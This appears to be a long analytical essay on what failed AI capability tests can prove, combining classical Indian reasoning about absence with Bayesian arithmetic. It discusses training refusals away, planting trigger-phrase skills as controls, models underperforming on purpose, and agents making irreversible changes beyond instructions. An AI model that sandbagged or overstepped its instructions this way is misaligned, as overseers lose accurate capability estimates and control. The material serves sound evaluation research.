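Even when the claim is precise and its locus is definite, test results do not settle what the model lacks. Imagine a program that is only a table listing every question in an evaluation beside a correct answer. It would get full marks but could not answer any new question. Harding and Sharadin give a human example, Kevin, who appears to distinguish Ming vases from forgeries but has memorised the labels of the vases in the test. Kumārila's reasoning from effect to power would go wrong here because something other than the power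 explains the effect.

A table could contain correct answers to every question in the field except the ones in the test. It would score zero and still give an attacker nearly everything they wanted. An empty table would also score zero, so the evaluators would have the same record in both cases. No statistical analysis of that record could show which table they had tested.

Real models are not built like either table, although some have seen test questions during training. The evaluators dismiss the second table because they believe that related skills tend to develop together as a model learns, a view that does not come from the test. On that view, a model that fails a hundred varied virology questions is unlikely to answer other virology questions correctly.

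This assumption is reasonable, and evaluators can partly check it by writing new questions. It is weakest when all the questions have something in common, such as an unusual answer format, because one obstacle could then cause every failure. It is also weaker for a model whose abilities are very uneven. Experts who disagree about how closely skills are correlated can therefore accept the same test results but disagree about what the model lacks.

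## Elicitation: whether the test gave the capability a chance to appear

A model can have an ability and still fail every question in a test if every question puts the same obstacle in its way. Nārāyaṇa's rule requires that everything needed to find a thing be in place, except the thing itself and whatever depends on it. This helps to find such obstacles. Nobody seems to have applied the rule to AI tests, but it is easy to turn into a checklist.

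*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers several of the items. It describes techniques for bringing out what a model can do, including prompts that encourage planning, tools such as a command line, software that leads the model through a task in stages, and copies of the model that criticise one another's answers. A searcher who followed Nārāyaṇa would also ask whether anyone would notice if the model succeeded.

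| What must be in place | How its lack can hide a capability | How evaluators can check |
|---|---|---|
| A suitable prompt | The model misunderstands the task or the answer format | Read the failed attempts and try other wordings |
| No refusals | The model declines a task it could do | Count refusals separately, or train them away |
| Tools | The task needs a program the model does not have | Have a person attempt it with the same tools |
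| Surrounding software | The model loses track of a long task | Compare several designs |
| Computation | The run stops before the model finishes | Raise the limit until the score levels off |
| Attempts | The model succeeds only now and then | Repeat the task many times |
| Further training | The model has the knowledge but uses it badly | Train it on similar tasks |
| Expertise | The testers do not know what to ask for | Bring in specialists |
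| A competent grader | A correct answer counts as wrong | Compare the grades with experts' judgments |

The exceptions in the rule apply here too. Evaluators must not supply the capability itself, or the model will succeed without having it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that when OpenAI researchers let a model browse the web during hacking exercises, they blocked the sites on which they had found solutions. Evaluators also need not supply what the model could reach only by using the capability. For example, a test of whether a model can take over a whole network need not give it access to the second computer if it cannot break into the first. But the test is defective if evaluators also want to know what the model would do on the second computer, because an attacker might get it past the first by other means.

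### Asking the question and recognising the answer

A refusal looks the same as an inability in a table of scores. OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025 with weights that anyone can download, scored zero on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. Human experts score about 20%. After Wallace and colleagues trained the model to comply and to know more biology, it did better than the experts.

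Evaluators who compare models often give them all the same prompt. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, points out that a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what that model could do. Evaluators who want to measure the upper end of its ability may have to revise the prompt over several rounds, and should record what they changed, why, and with what effect. This tuning can inflate a score if the revised prompt helps only with the test's own questions. That error does little harm when the result is null, because failure even with such a prompt is stronger evidence of inability.

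The task itself may be broken. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* warns that tests in which a model acts through other programs depend on many pieces of software, and a bug in any of them can make a task impossible. The pass rate does not show whether this happened, or whether more engineering would have let the model solve more tasks. Evaluators have to read the records of failed runs to find out, much as the man in the dark room has to consider where he has felt with his hands.

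Where people use the model during the test, their skill is one of the conditions. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. It also recommends specifying how familiar the participants are with the model and whether they have time to learn from repeated use. Testing the model alone helps researchers interpret a null result. If the model does well alone but people with it do no better than people without it, the obstacle was probably how the participants used it, and more practised users might do better.

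The last condition concerns the grader. Many tests use a second language model to mark the answers, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to compare that model's marks with human judgments on a representative sample. This check misses the error when both the model and the human experts would mark a correct but unfamiliar answer wrong.

### Tools and surrounding software

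The largest known change came from putting new software around an existing model. In an example from Barnett and Thiergart, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws known as buffer overflows in a 2024 benchmark. A project called Naptime then gave the model a different scaffold, the program that passes it information, runs its commands and returns the results. With the same weights, the model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The original 5% was far below the limit of its ability.

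*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), a controlled comparison of newer models, found smaller but still large effects. Starace ran five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, with three attempts planned per question. One scaffold alternated between thinking and acting, another wrote a plan and then carried it out, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold reached 28 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

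That figure leaves out runs affected by a software fault. If those runs are counted as failures, the gap is 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different browsing tools from the other two, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the scaffold. This difference in tools hardly matters to a developer interpreting a null result, because an attacker could still use a capability that appears only with better tools.

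On the harder questions, with the faulty runs removed, Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds than the smaller Anthropic models did, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. So evaluators cannot assume that the problem will disappear as models improve. For this reason METR, a research group that estimates the length of tasks that models can complete, treats its published figures as reasonable lower bounds. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and less on the rest.

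### Computation and repeated attempts

A model working on a long task uses up tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes, and evaluators usually cap the number. A run that reaches the cap counts as a failure even if the model was close to a solution. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the cap matters by running six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, with caps of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. Each model attempted each task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts it was told whether each answer was right, and in the other half only that the answer had been saved.

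| Benchmark | Usual limit in tokens | Raised limit | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
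| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The two large gains are uncertain, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. The small gains on the software benchmarks do not show that computation is unimportant there, because the usual limits were already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks between 1 and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, the limit rose more than six hundredfold and the scores hardly moved, which is good evidence that the models had got as far as they could by that method.

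Extra answers raised scores on every benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right and 9 points when it did not. In both conditions, a task counted as solved if any answer was correct, which overstates what someone could do if they could not tell which answer was right.

Low token limits have misled evaluators most clearly in cyber tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes trials with the security firm Irregular in which about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost about $10, which almost any attacker could afford. AISI also estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models complete its narrow cyber tasks 80% of the time when a skilled person would need roughly two hours. With 50 million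 tokens, that task length rises to roughly 14 hours.

More computation does not always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which researchers simulated different token limits for a model on a set of hacking tasks. Substantially larger limits barely improved its success rate, even though the model had reached its token limit in about 81% of its failures. It was probably using the tokens on unproductive work.

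Evaluators can therefore learn more from a curve of scores against computation than from a single score. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the test was not fit to establish a limit. If it has flattened, the model may have reached its limit, or something else in the set-up, such as a cap on the number of steps, may be holding it back. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau in seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. But McFadyen and colleagues, using a simulated network of the same kind, saw the curve flatten for two of five models. One appeared to lack the skill to get further, while the other had already completed most of the steps.

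Comparisons with people raise a similar problem. PaperBench tests whether models can replicate machine-learning papers. Human researchers scored about twice as high on it as the best model, but they had four times as long, as joelbkr points out in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*. A model may fall short of experts partly because it had less time.

### How often published research states its conditions

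Readers can judge whether a test was fit only if its authors describe the set-up, and academic papers seldom do. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, an audit first published in May 2026, examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models, many of them in medicine, law, education and coding. They used a language model to extract the details and checked samples of its work against human coders. They could read the full text of about a quarter of the papers. Of these:

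- 18.4% gave the date of the evaluation;
- 21.2% of those on models with a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, stated whether it was on;
- 5.6% of those on models that can use tools stated whether the model had any;
- 1.2% of those the researchers could assess stated every setting that applied.

The models were also behind the best available. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the median paper's best model scored 10.45 points below the leading model at the time of the evaluation. That shortfall is roughly 30% larger than the improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the later Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year. The 10.45-point figure depends heavily on a guess, because most papers don't say when the evaluation took place and Gringras and Salahshoor assumed it was 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers they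 could analyse that did give a date, the median gap was 3.5 points.

About half of the abstracts nonetheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general. In Kumārila's terms this is a mistake about the locus, like searching one room and reporting on the house. Poor elicitation is a different mistake, which the index does not capture because it measures which model the researchers chose and not how much more they could have got out of it. The audit found no clear difference in strength between the models tested in papers with negative conclusions and those tested in other papers. It did not cover companies' own tests for dangerous capabilities, and companies may describe their methods more fully. Its figures on reporting are still a reason for caution about citing a published failure as evidence that a model cannot do something.

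### Training the model towards the danger

Prompts and tools don't change a model's weights, but attackers can also train an open-weight model further. In worst-case fine-tuning, the developer therefore trains a private copy for the dangerous task and then tests that copy. This changes the claim from one about what the model can do now to one about what someone could train it to do, like the difference between curd already in the milk and curd that someone could make from it.

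Wallace and colleagues did this with gpt-oss before its release. They imagined an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at most several million dollars for computing. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. One stage rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests and brought refusals close to zero. For biology, they added specialist questions, laboratory protocols with errors inserted by another model, and practice with a web browser. For hacking, they used 264 competition exercises in which players break into a system to find hidden text.

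The training raised the model's biology scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing, but it still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols. The training made little difference in hacking. The model improved slightly on professional-level exercises, by an amount that could be chance, and no other method the researchers tried added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live system probably could not.

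OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that even this version did not reach the "High" capability level in either field. In biology, that level means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. Much of the support for this conclusion came from a comparison with o3, an OpenAI model that did better on most of the tests and that the company had already judged to be below "High". The comparison is reasonable, but if OpenAI had underestimated o3, it would have underestimated gpt-oss as well.

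The method is the most demanding form of elicitation in these studies. It revealed an inability to hack that was not due to refusals, since the original model never refused those tasks. But "worst case" overstates it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple scaffolds and did not restore the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. Barnett and Thiergart raise the more basic problem that nobody can train a model on examples they do not have, so the method may miss abilities beyond those of the people who design the training.

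How gpt-oss failed also makes Nārāyaṇa's rule harder to apply. Many of its failures had little to do with hacking. It wasted time on slow commands, misread the limits of its tools and gave up on promising approaches. These failures support the claim that the model cannot carry out an attack alone. They are weaker evidence that a skilled team could not use it for an attack, because the team may be able to prevent them with better software. If so, the test was less fit for that second claim than it looked.

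### Positive controls

One way to check all the conditions at once is to show that the test finds the capability when it is present. Wallace and colleagues had only a partial control of this kind. They built five simulated computer networks, and every model scored zero unless it received hints. The hinted successes showed that the networks worked and that the scoring program could register a success. But they did not show that the test would reveal an ability to succeed without hints, because the hints may have supplied what the models lacked. The researchers expected that a professional could solve all five networks, but they had no human results. A person who solved them unaided with the same tools would have been a better control.

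A harder test can get its control later, when a model first passes it. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, its simulated corporate network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. For a long time no model could complete it, and outsiders might have suspected that the task was impossible for a model. Then a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first to solve both of AISI's simulated networks from start to finish, according to McFadyen and colleagues. This removed the suspicion. But AISI found that no model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens, so a test with a lower limit would still be unfit, even if it were otherwise identical.

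Evaluators can also test their methods by planting a skill. One team trains a copy of the model to perform a task only when the prompt contains a secret phrase, and a second team tries to bring the skill out without knowing the phrase. If the second team fails, its methods missed a capability that was certainly there, and its null results on other models deserve little trust. A success is less informative, because it shows only that the methods can recover at least one hidden skill, which rules out the crudest faults, such as a broken grader.

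A planted skill may be much easier to recover than a natural one. The first team planted it with a short course of training, so another short course may be enough to release it, and it depends on a single switch. A model that picked up an ability over months of ordinary training may be able to use it only in combination with several others, or only after many steps in the right surroundings. The control is closer to the real case if the planted skill is as difficult and varied as the one the evaluators fear. Even then, they assume the two are alike in whatever makes a skill hard to find, and they cannot check this until they have found the natural one.

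### Deployment as a second search

After a release, millions of users extend the search by trying prompts and tools that no test team thought of. Under the rule of fitness, a long period without incident only counts as evidence that the model cannot do serious harm if people would have noticed an incident, traced it to the model and recorded it.

Such evidence works when people would have noticed the thing if it were there. In Pārthasārathi's assembly, everyone would have noticed a lion, but not a mouse. If a model let ordinary users take down power stations, it would be widely known. But if it saved a skilled attacker a month of work on a virus, the attacker would have good reason to keep quiet, and investigators who found the virus might never learn that a model had helped.

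A developer that runs a model on its own servers can search its logs for misuse. Some misuse does come to light, since Wallace and colleagues cite reports of people using existing models to write fraudulent emails and attack code. But nobody has comparable records for an open-weight model running on private computers. And if a hosted model's filters and refusals have worked, the absence of recorded misuse is little evidence of what the weights could do without them.

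A capable group must also have attempted an attack before a year without a successful one can count as a failed search. Legitimate uses can be more informative. Thousands of security researchers look for software flaws with every new model and gain credit when they find one. If none of them reports finding a certain kind of flaw with a model, that is better evidence than silence from criminals, because the researchers would have announced a success.

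### Whether any test can be fit

Elicitation can always be improved, but this makes a test unfit only if the improvement would have changed the result. A critic therefore can't dismiss every null result just because better elicitation was possible. A person who looks for a pot on the floor by lamplight could have used a brighter lamp, but would have seen the pot anyway if one had been there.

People know they would see a pot if it were there, but they often don't know whether a test would reveal a model's capability. Evaluators can compare a model's shortfall with the gains that better elicitation has produced elsewhere. Extra tokens have produced gains well above two points, so a model two points below a threshold might reach it with more tokens. This is less likely for a model that has made no progress on any step at any budget. The comparison is sensible, but it covers only gains from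 existing methods. Before Naptime, few people would have allowed for a rise from 5% to 71%.

So the critic is right about the unbounded claim that no method of elicitation would succeed. But most decisions need only the bounded claim that an attacker with stated resources would not succeed. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) deny that tests can establish a model's upper limit, but accept that tests could in principle establish the bounded claim for human misuse. Evaluators do not have to find everything the model could do, but they have to be better than the attackers at finding what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators an advantage, such as a version of the model without safety training and the right to train it further, while the public can only send monitored requests. AISI also uses elicitation experiments to model attackers with different skills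 and amounts of computing power.

The reply succeeds if the evaluators' advantage over attackers is real, but they can lose it. If thieves take the weights, or a developer publishes them, the evaluators have little advantage left. A state may have specialists whose abilities are secret, so outsiders don't know how skilled the evaluators need to be. The evaluators are also only one team, and they have to do better than the luckiest of all the groups that might try, since one group may find a prompt that each had only a small chance of discovering. Evaluators can allow for some of this by testing with several times the resources they expect the attacker to have.

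The reply does not apply to harm that a model might cause on its own, because there is no attacker whose budget sets the standard, and the model may be able to use abilities that nobody knows how to elicit. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators would have to elicit close to the model's full capability, and that it is unclear how anyone could show that they had. This is even harder if the model might underperform on purpose.

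## Detection power: how much a failed search proves

A test's detection power is the probability that it would reveal a capability if the model had it. Evaluators can estimate this probability, though they are seldom certain that a test would have revealed the capability. Dharmakīrti and Nārāyaṇa treated a search as either fit or unfit. Applying probabilities to their condition is a modern step that lets evaluators calculate how much a null result should change anyone's mind.

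### What a null result does to a probability

Suppose 300 of 1,000 models have a dangerous capability. Evaluators give all 1,000 a test with a detection power of 0.9 and no false positives. The test finds the capability in 270 models and misses it in 30. The 700 models that lack the capability also give null results, for a total of 730. A model with a null result therefore has a 30 in 730 chance of having the capability, or 4.1%, compared with 30% before the test.

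Bayes' rule puts this in general form. Let *c* be the probability, before the test, that the model has the capability (the prior), and let *d* be the detection power. After a null result, the probability (the posterior) is:

*c*(1 − *d*) / [*c*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *c*)]

The calculation is simpler in odds, the probability that the capability is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A null result multiplies the odds by 1 − *d*. This multiplier is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the capability is present divided by its probability if the capability is absent. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of absence.

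| Detection power | Posterior from a 10% prior | From a 30% prior | From a 70% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 17.6% | 53.8% |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 4.1% | 18.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is true only of the top row, where the test could not have found anything. Someone who sees no pot in a dark room is in this position, as is someone who sees no *piśāca* in a lit room. In every other row, the null result lowers the probability, though sometimes not by much.

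Real tests can also give a positive result when the capability is absent, for example because a grader accepts a wrong answer. If this happens with probability *f*, the likelihood ratio of a null result is (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*), so a null result is evidence of absence whenever *d* is greater than *f*. The likelihood ratio of a success is *d*/*f*. With *d* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.01, a success multiplies the odds by 90, while a null result divides them by only about 10. This illustrates Barnett and Thiergart's point that a success proves more than a failure, which holds as long as false negatives are more likely than false positives.

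Dharmakīrti required that an observer would inevitably have perceived the thing if it were there, which corresponds to a detection power of 1. The prior matters only when the power is lower than that, and two readers of the same null result can then reasonably reach different conclusions. If a test with a power of 0.9 finds nothing, a reader who initially gave the capability a 10% probability would lower it to 1.1%, while one who started at 70% would lower it to 18.9%. Evaluators can state the test's detection power and let readers apply it to their own priors, but they can't settle this disagreement by describing the test more fully.

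### Repeated trials and the rule of three

Repeating an attempt can raise detection power. If a model that has the capability succeeds in a fraction *r* of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the detection power of *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The same formula gives the chance that an attacker who keeps trying succeeds at least once in *n* attempts. With a success rate of 2%, detection power is 2% for one attempt and 99.8% for 300.

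Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, tested nine models on tasks in simulated business databases and recorded when they caused damage, meaning irreversible changes outside their instructions. No model caused damage on every run of any task. In the 13 pairings of a model and a task that produced damage during development, a single run showed no damage 80% of the time, so one run had a detection power of 20%. The most capable model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task. At that rate, evaluators would need 18 runs to bring the chance of missing the problem below 5%. Khurdi studied the models' behavior rather than their capabilities, but the same calculation applies to capability tests.

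Evaluators usually don't know *r* in advance, but they can calculate which success rates would have made an unbroken run of failures unlikely. Setting (1 − *r*)ⁿ, the chance that every attempt fails, equal to 0.05 gives a rate of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This result is called the rule of three. If *n* independent trials produce no success, the success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. After 300 failures, the bound is about 1%.

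The "95%" describes the method. A model with a success rate of 1% or more would have succeeded at least once in about 95% of such tests. The probability that this model's rate is below 1% also depends on the prior, so it need not be 95%.

Medical researchers apply the rule to side effects that nobody observed in a trial. If none of 1,500 patients has a certain reaction, its rate is probably below 1 in 500. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who compare drug studies, recommends checking how thorough the methods of detection were, as well as how many patients took part and for how long. The check on thoroughness concerns fitness. If the doctors never asked about headaches, they might record none among 1,500 patients, and the formula would still give 1 in 500.

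The bound also applies only to attempts like those in the test. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contains very little snow and whose owner lives where it snows all winter. Srivastava proves that if the expected number of encounters with the dangerous condition during testing is at most one-sixth, no estimate based on the test results can guarantee an average error smaller than about a fifth of the risk that the condition adds in use.

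*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) shows that evaluators can establish a model's average performance on a known distribution of tasks by sampling from it. But they generally cannot establish that the model is right on every task, because all its errors may be on tasks they did not try. For the same reason, they cannot establish that a model fails on every task, as the look-up table example showed.

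### Distinguishing a low rate from a lower one

Developers often want to show that a model's rate of harmful output is acceptably low rather than zero. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how well a clean result distinguishes a worrying rate from an acceptable one in red-team evaluations, which are tests where people or programs try to make a model produce harmful output. Kaur's main example uses a worrying rate of 1 in 1,000 and an acceptable rate of half that. A model with the worrying rate has a 59% chance of getting through 520 prompts without a harmful output, and one with the acceptable rate has a 77% chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test would still give the worrying one a probability of 43.5% afterward.

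The evidence is weak partly because the two rates are so close. If the alternative were a model that never produced harmful output, the same clean result would have a likelihood ratio of 0.59, and the probability would still fall only from 50% to 37% after 520 prompts.

Tests of this size do much better with common harms. If the true rate is 1%, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of a clean result below 5%. Kaur calls a clean result from a model with that rate a "false certification". At a rate of 1 in 1,000, evaluators need almost 3,000 prompts for the same standard. The required number is inversely proportional to the rate, so for very rare harms nobody can afford to run enough prompts. With a ceiling of 100,000 independent prompts, Kaur puts the boundary near 1.4 in 100,000. Below that rate, even a clean result on all 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds that the model has the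 worrying rate rather than half that rate.

Nobody has measured the relevant rates well, so Kaur does not say that any particular biological or chemical danger falls below this boundary. But where a danger might fall below it, a larger set of prompts will not help, and developers need a different kind of evidence.

How much evidence evaluators need depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would be a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and that the two hypotheses start out equally likely. Kaur shows that a null result then has to multiply the odds that the model is dangerous by 1/100 or less to justify release. If the hypotheses are rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, evaluators would need 9,204 clean prompts.

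Kaur also argues that critics have been too hard on clean results, because at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one observed harmful output. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison is misleading because both results point towards safety. A model with a rate of 1% should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, and one with half that rate should produce two or three. Seeing only one therefore also favours the lower rate, as Kaur acknowledges elsewhere. The comparison does not show that a clean result can outweigh a sign of danger at that rate.

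Kaur's most useful result is that one skilled search can provide as much evidence as thousands of routine prompts. Suppose a red-team campaign gets harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous are divided by nine. If simple prompts get harmful output from dangerous models 1 time in 1,000 and from acceptable models half as often, about 4,400 of them would have to fail to have the same effect. The 90% and 10% figures are illustrative.

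The campaign must also distinguish acceptable models from unacceptable ones. If it got harmful output from 85% of acceptable models, one failed campaign would reduce the odds by only a third. In tests of ability, the success rate on models that lack the capability should be close to zero, since a model cannot regularly do what it is unable to do. The success rate on models that have the capability is harder to establish, but evaluators can estimate it by running the campaign on a model known to have it. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them.

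If an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the previous answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial would need a new start, with a different person or random seed. An evaluator who entered a hundred trials into the formula instead of one would greatly overstate the evidence.

### Choosing the number of trials in advance

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), treats the absence of a capability as something a test has to prove. Evaluators first choose a threshold, such as a success rate of 1%. They then assume that the model's rate is at or above it, and reject this assumption only if it would make the results very unlikely. With no successes, the calculation is the same as the rule of three. Fifty failures don't support a claim that the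 rate is below 1%, because they are compatible with rates of up to 5.8%.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered, because the evaluators had run too few trials to support the thresholds their policy claims implied. The models tested may well have lacked the capabilities, but the results did not establish that.

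If evaluators run the minimum 299 trials and allow no successes, a model with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, will still fail the test about a quarter of the time. They can make this less likely by running more trials and allowing a few successes. They can also use a sequential test, recalculating the likelihood ratio after each trial and stopping when it reaches one of two limits set in advance. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their version needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent, which matters when one attempt takes hours.

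Testing for many capabilities at once raises the chance of wrongly clearing at least one, so Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply a stricter standard of proof to each. With ten capabilities, the simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, lowers the permitted error for each from 5% to 0.5%. This raises the number of clean trials required per capability from 299 to 528.

Vaccaro and colleagues, by contrast, warn in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that Bonferroni corrections can hide real risks. The two recommendations are compatible because the tests start from opposite assumptions. In the trials Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, the starting assumption is that a model gives people no extra ability to cause harm, so a stricter standard makes danger harder to detect. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi start by assuming that the capability is present, so a stricter standard makes it harder to declare a model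 safe.

For trials with human participants, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend choosing the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold improvement, and recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If the trial finds no significant difference, researchers should then run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects larger than a limit they set beforehand. A small trial can easily find no significant difference, but it will usually fail an equivalence test because its estimate is too uncertain.

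Detection power also depends on how capable the model is. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) place dangers on a single scale and assign the tests a sensitivity at each level. Tests at any level between a threshold and the model's true ability can reveal that the model has crossed the threshold. If the sensitivity over those levels adds up to *S*, the chance of missing the crossing altogether is e^(−*S*). When *S* is 3, that chance is about 5%, which is also why there is a 3 in the rule of three.

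In one of their illustrations, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. If the tests have constant, fairly low sensitivity, evaluators have just under a 10% chance of missing the crossing by the time models reach the top of the scale. If the tests become much less sensitive above level 6, because nobody has had time to write harder ones, the chance rises to 40%. If the threshold lies in the thinly tested part of the scale, the chance exceeds 80%. Evaluators therefore need good tests above a threshold as well as below it. But the formula adds up sensitivities, which assumes that failing to detect danger at one level doesn't make failure at the next more likely. A fault common to all the tests, such as a poor scaffold, would make the true chance of missing the crossing higher than the formula gives.

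### Null results and "any elicitation"

Kaur makes a much stronger argument about the unbounded claim of inability, the claim that no elicitation procedure could make a model produce a harmful output. Kaur says a null result has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for that claim, however many prompts the evaluators use, because a model that has the capability is nearly as likely to give a null result as one that lacks it.

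This is true of some capabilities. If a model can design a pathogen only after a month of specialised training, its answers to ordinary prompts will look like those of a model that can never do it, and more prompts will not help. But Kaur gives no reason to think every capability is like this. Many models that can do something under the best elicitation can also do it, less often, under merely good elicitation. If the success rate with the evaluators' own method is above zero, the likelihood ratio falls towards zero as they add trials.

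Evaluators have to average over the ways the capability might be present. Suppose they think that, if the model has it, there is a 60% chance that their method would sometimes bring it out and a 40% chance that only another method would. Enough failed trials would nearly rule out the first possibility but would be no evidence against the second, so the likelihood ratio cannot fall below 0.4. A prior of 30% would therefore fall only to about 15%.

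So a null result provides almost no evidence about "any elicitation" when evaluators have no reason to think their method would reach the capability. The stronger their reason, the more evidence the result can provide. The same is true for the bounded claim about what an attacker with stated resources could get the model to do, except that methods the attacker couldn't use don't count.

### Three hundred failures with one method

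An example with invented numbers shows how much this limit matters. Evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. If it can, each attempt has a 2% chance of success with adequate elicitation and no chance with inadequate elicitation. They run 300 trials, and none succeeds.

With adequate elicitation, a capable model would fail all 300 trials with probability 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.0023. Let *a* be the probability that the elicitation is adequate. The probability that a capable model gives this null result is then:

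(1 − *a*) + *a* × 0.0023

If *a* is 0.8, this comes to about 0.202. The evaluators multiply it by the prior of 0.3 to get 0.061. A model without the capability always gives a null result, so that case contributes its full prior of 0.7. The posterior probability that the model has the capability is 0.061/(0.061 + 0.7), or about 8%. If *a* is 0.99, the posterior is about 0.5%.

| Trials without a success | Posterior if *a* = 0.8 | If *a* = 0.99 | If *a* = 1 |
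|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 50 | 17.4% | 13.7% | 13.5% |
| 100 | 11.6% | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| 300 | 8.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 7.9% | 0.4% | practically 0% |

The first 100 trials are useful in every column. After 300 trials, another 700 lower the posterior in the second column by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because they repeat a search that has already ruled out everything it could reach. Similarly, if the man in the dark room feels the same strip of floor 300 times, he becomes very sure that the ring is not there, but he learns nothing about the corner he never touches.

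The mathematical reason is that the trials are not independent. They all use the same elicitation, so if it is inadequate for one trial, it is inadequate for all. An evaluator who overlooked this might average the two cases, take a capable model's success rate to be 0.8 × 2%, or 1.6%, and apply the formula for independent trials. The posterior would then be 0.34%, less than a twentieth of the correct figure.

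Milder dependence is common. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that fails on one version is likely to fail on the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. In one of Kaur's examples, there are 25 prompts per template and the correlation is only 0.1, so the divisor is 3.4. A set of 520 such prompts is equivalent to about 153 independent ones. Kaur found that none of the nine developer documents reviewed, published between 2023 and 2025, reported what readers would need to make this correction.

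To improve on 8%, the evaluators in the example need evidence about their elicitation, such as a positive control. A weak control helps only a little. Suppose they test their method on a planted skill that an adequate method would always find and an inadequate one would find half the time. If the method finds the skill, *a* rises from 80% to 89%. To raise *a* from 80% to 99%, they need evidence that is about 25 times as likely if the elicitation is adequate as if it is not.

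### A wreck in an area already searched

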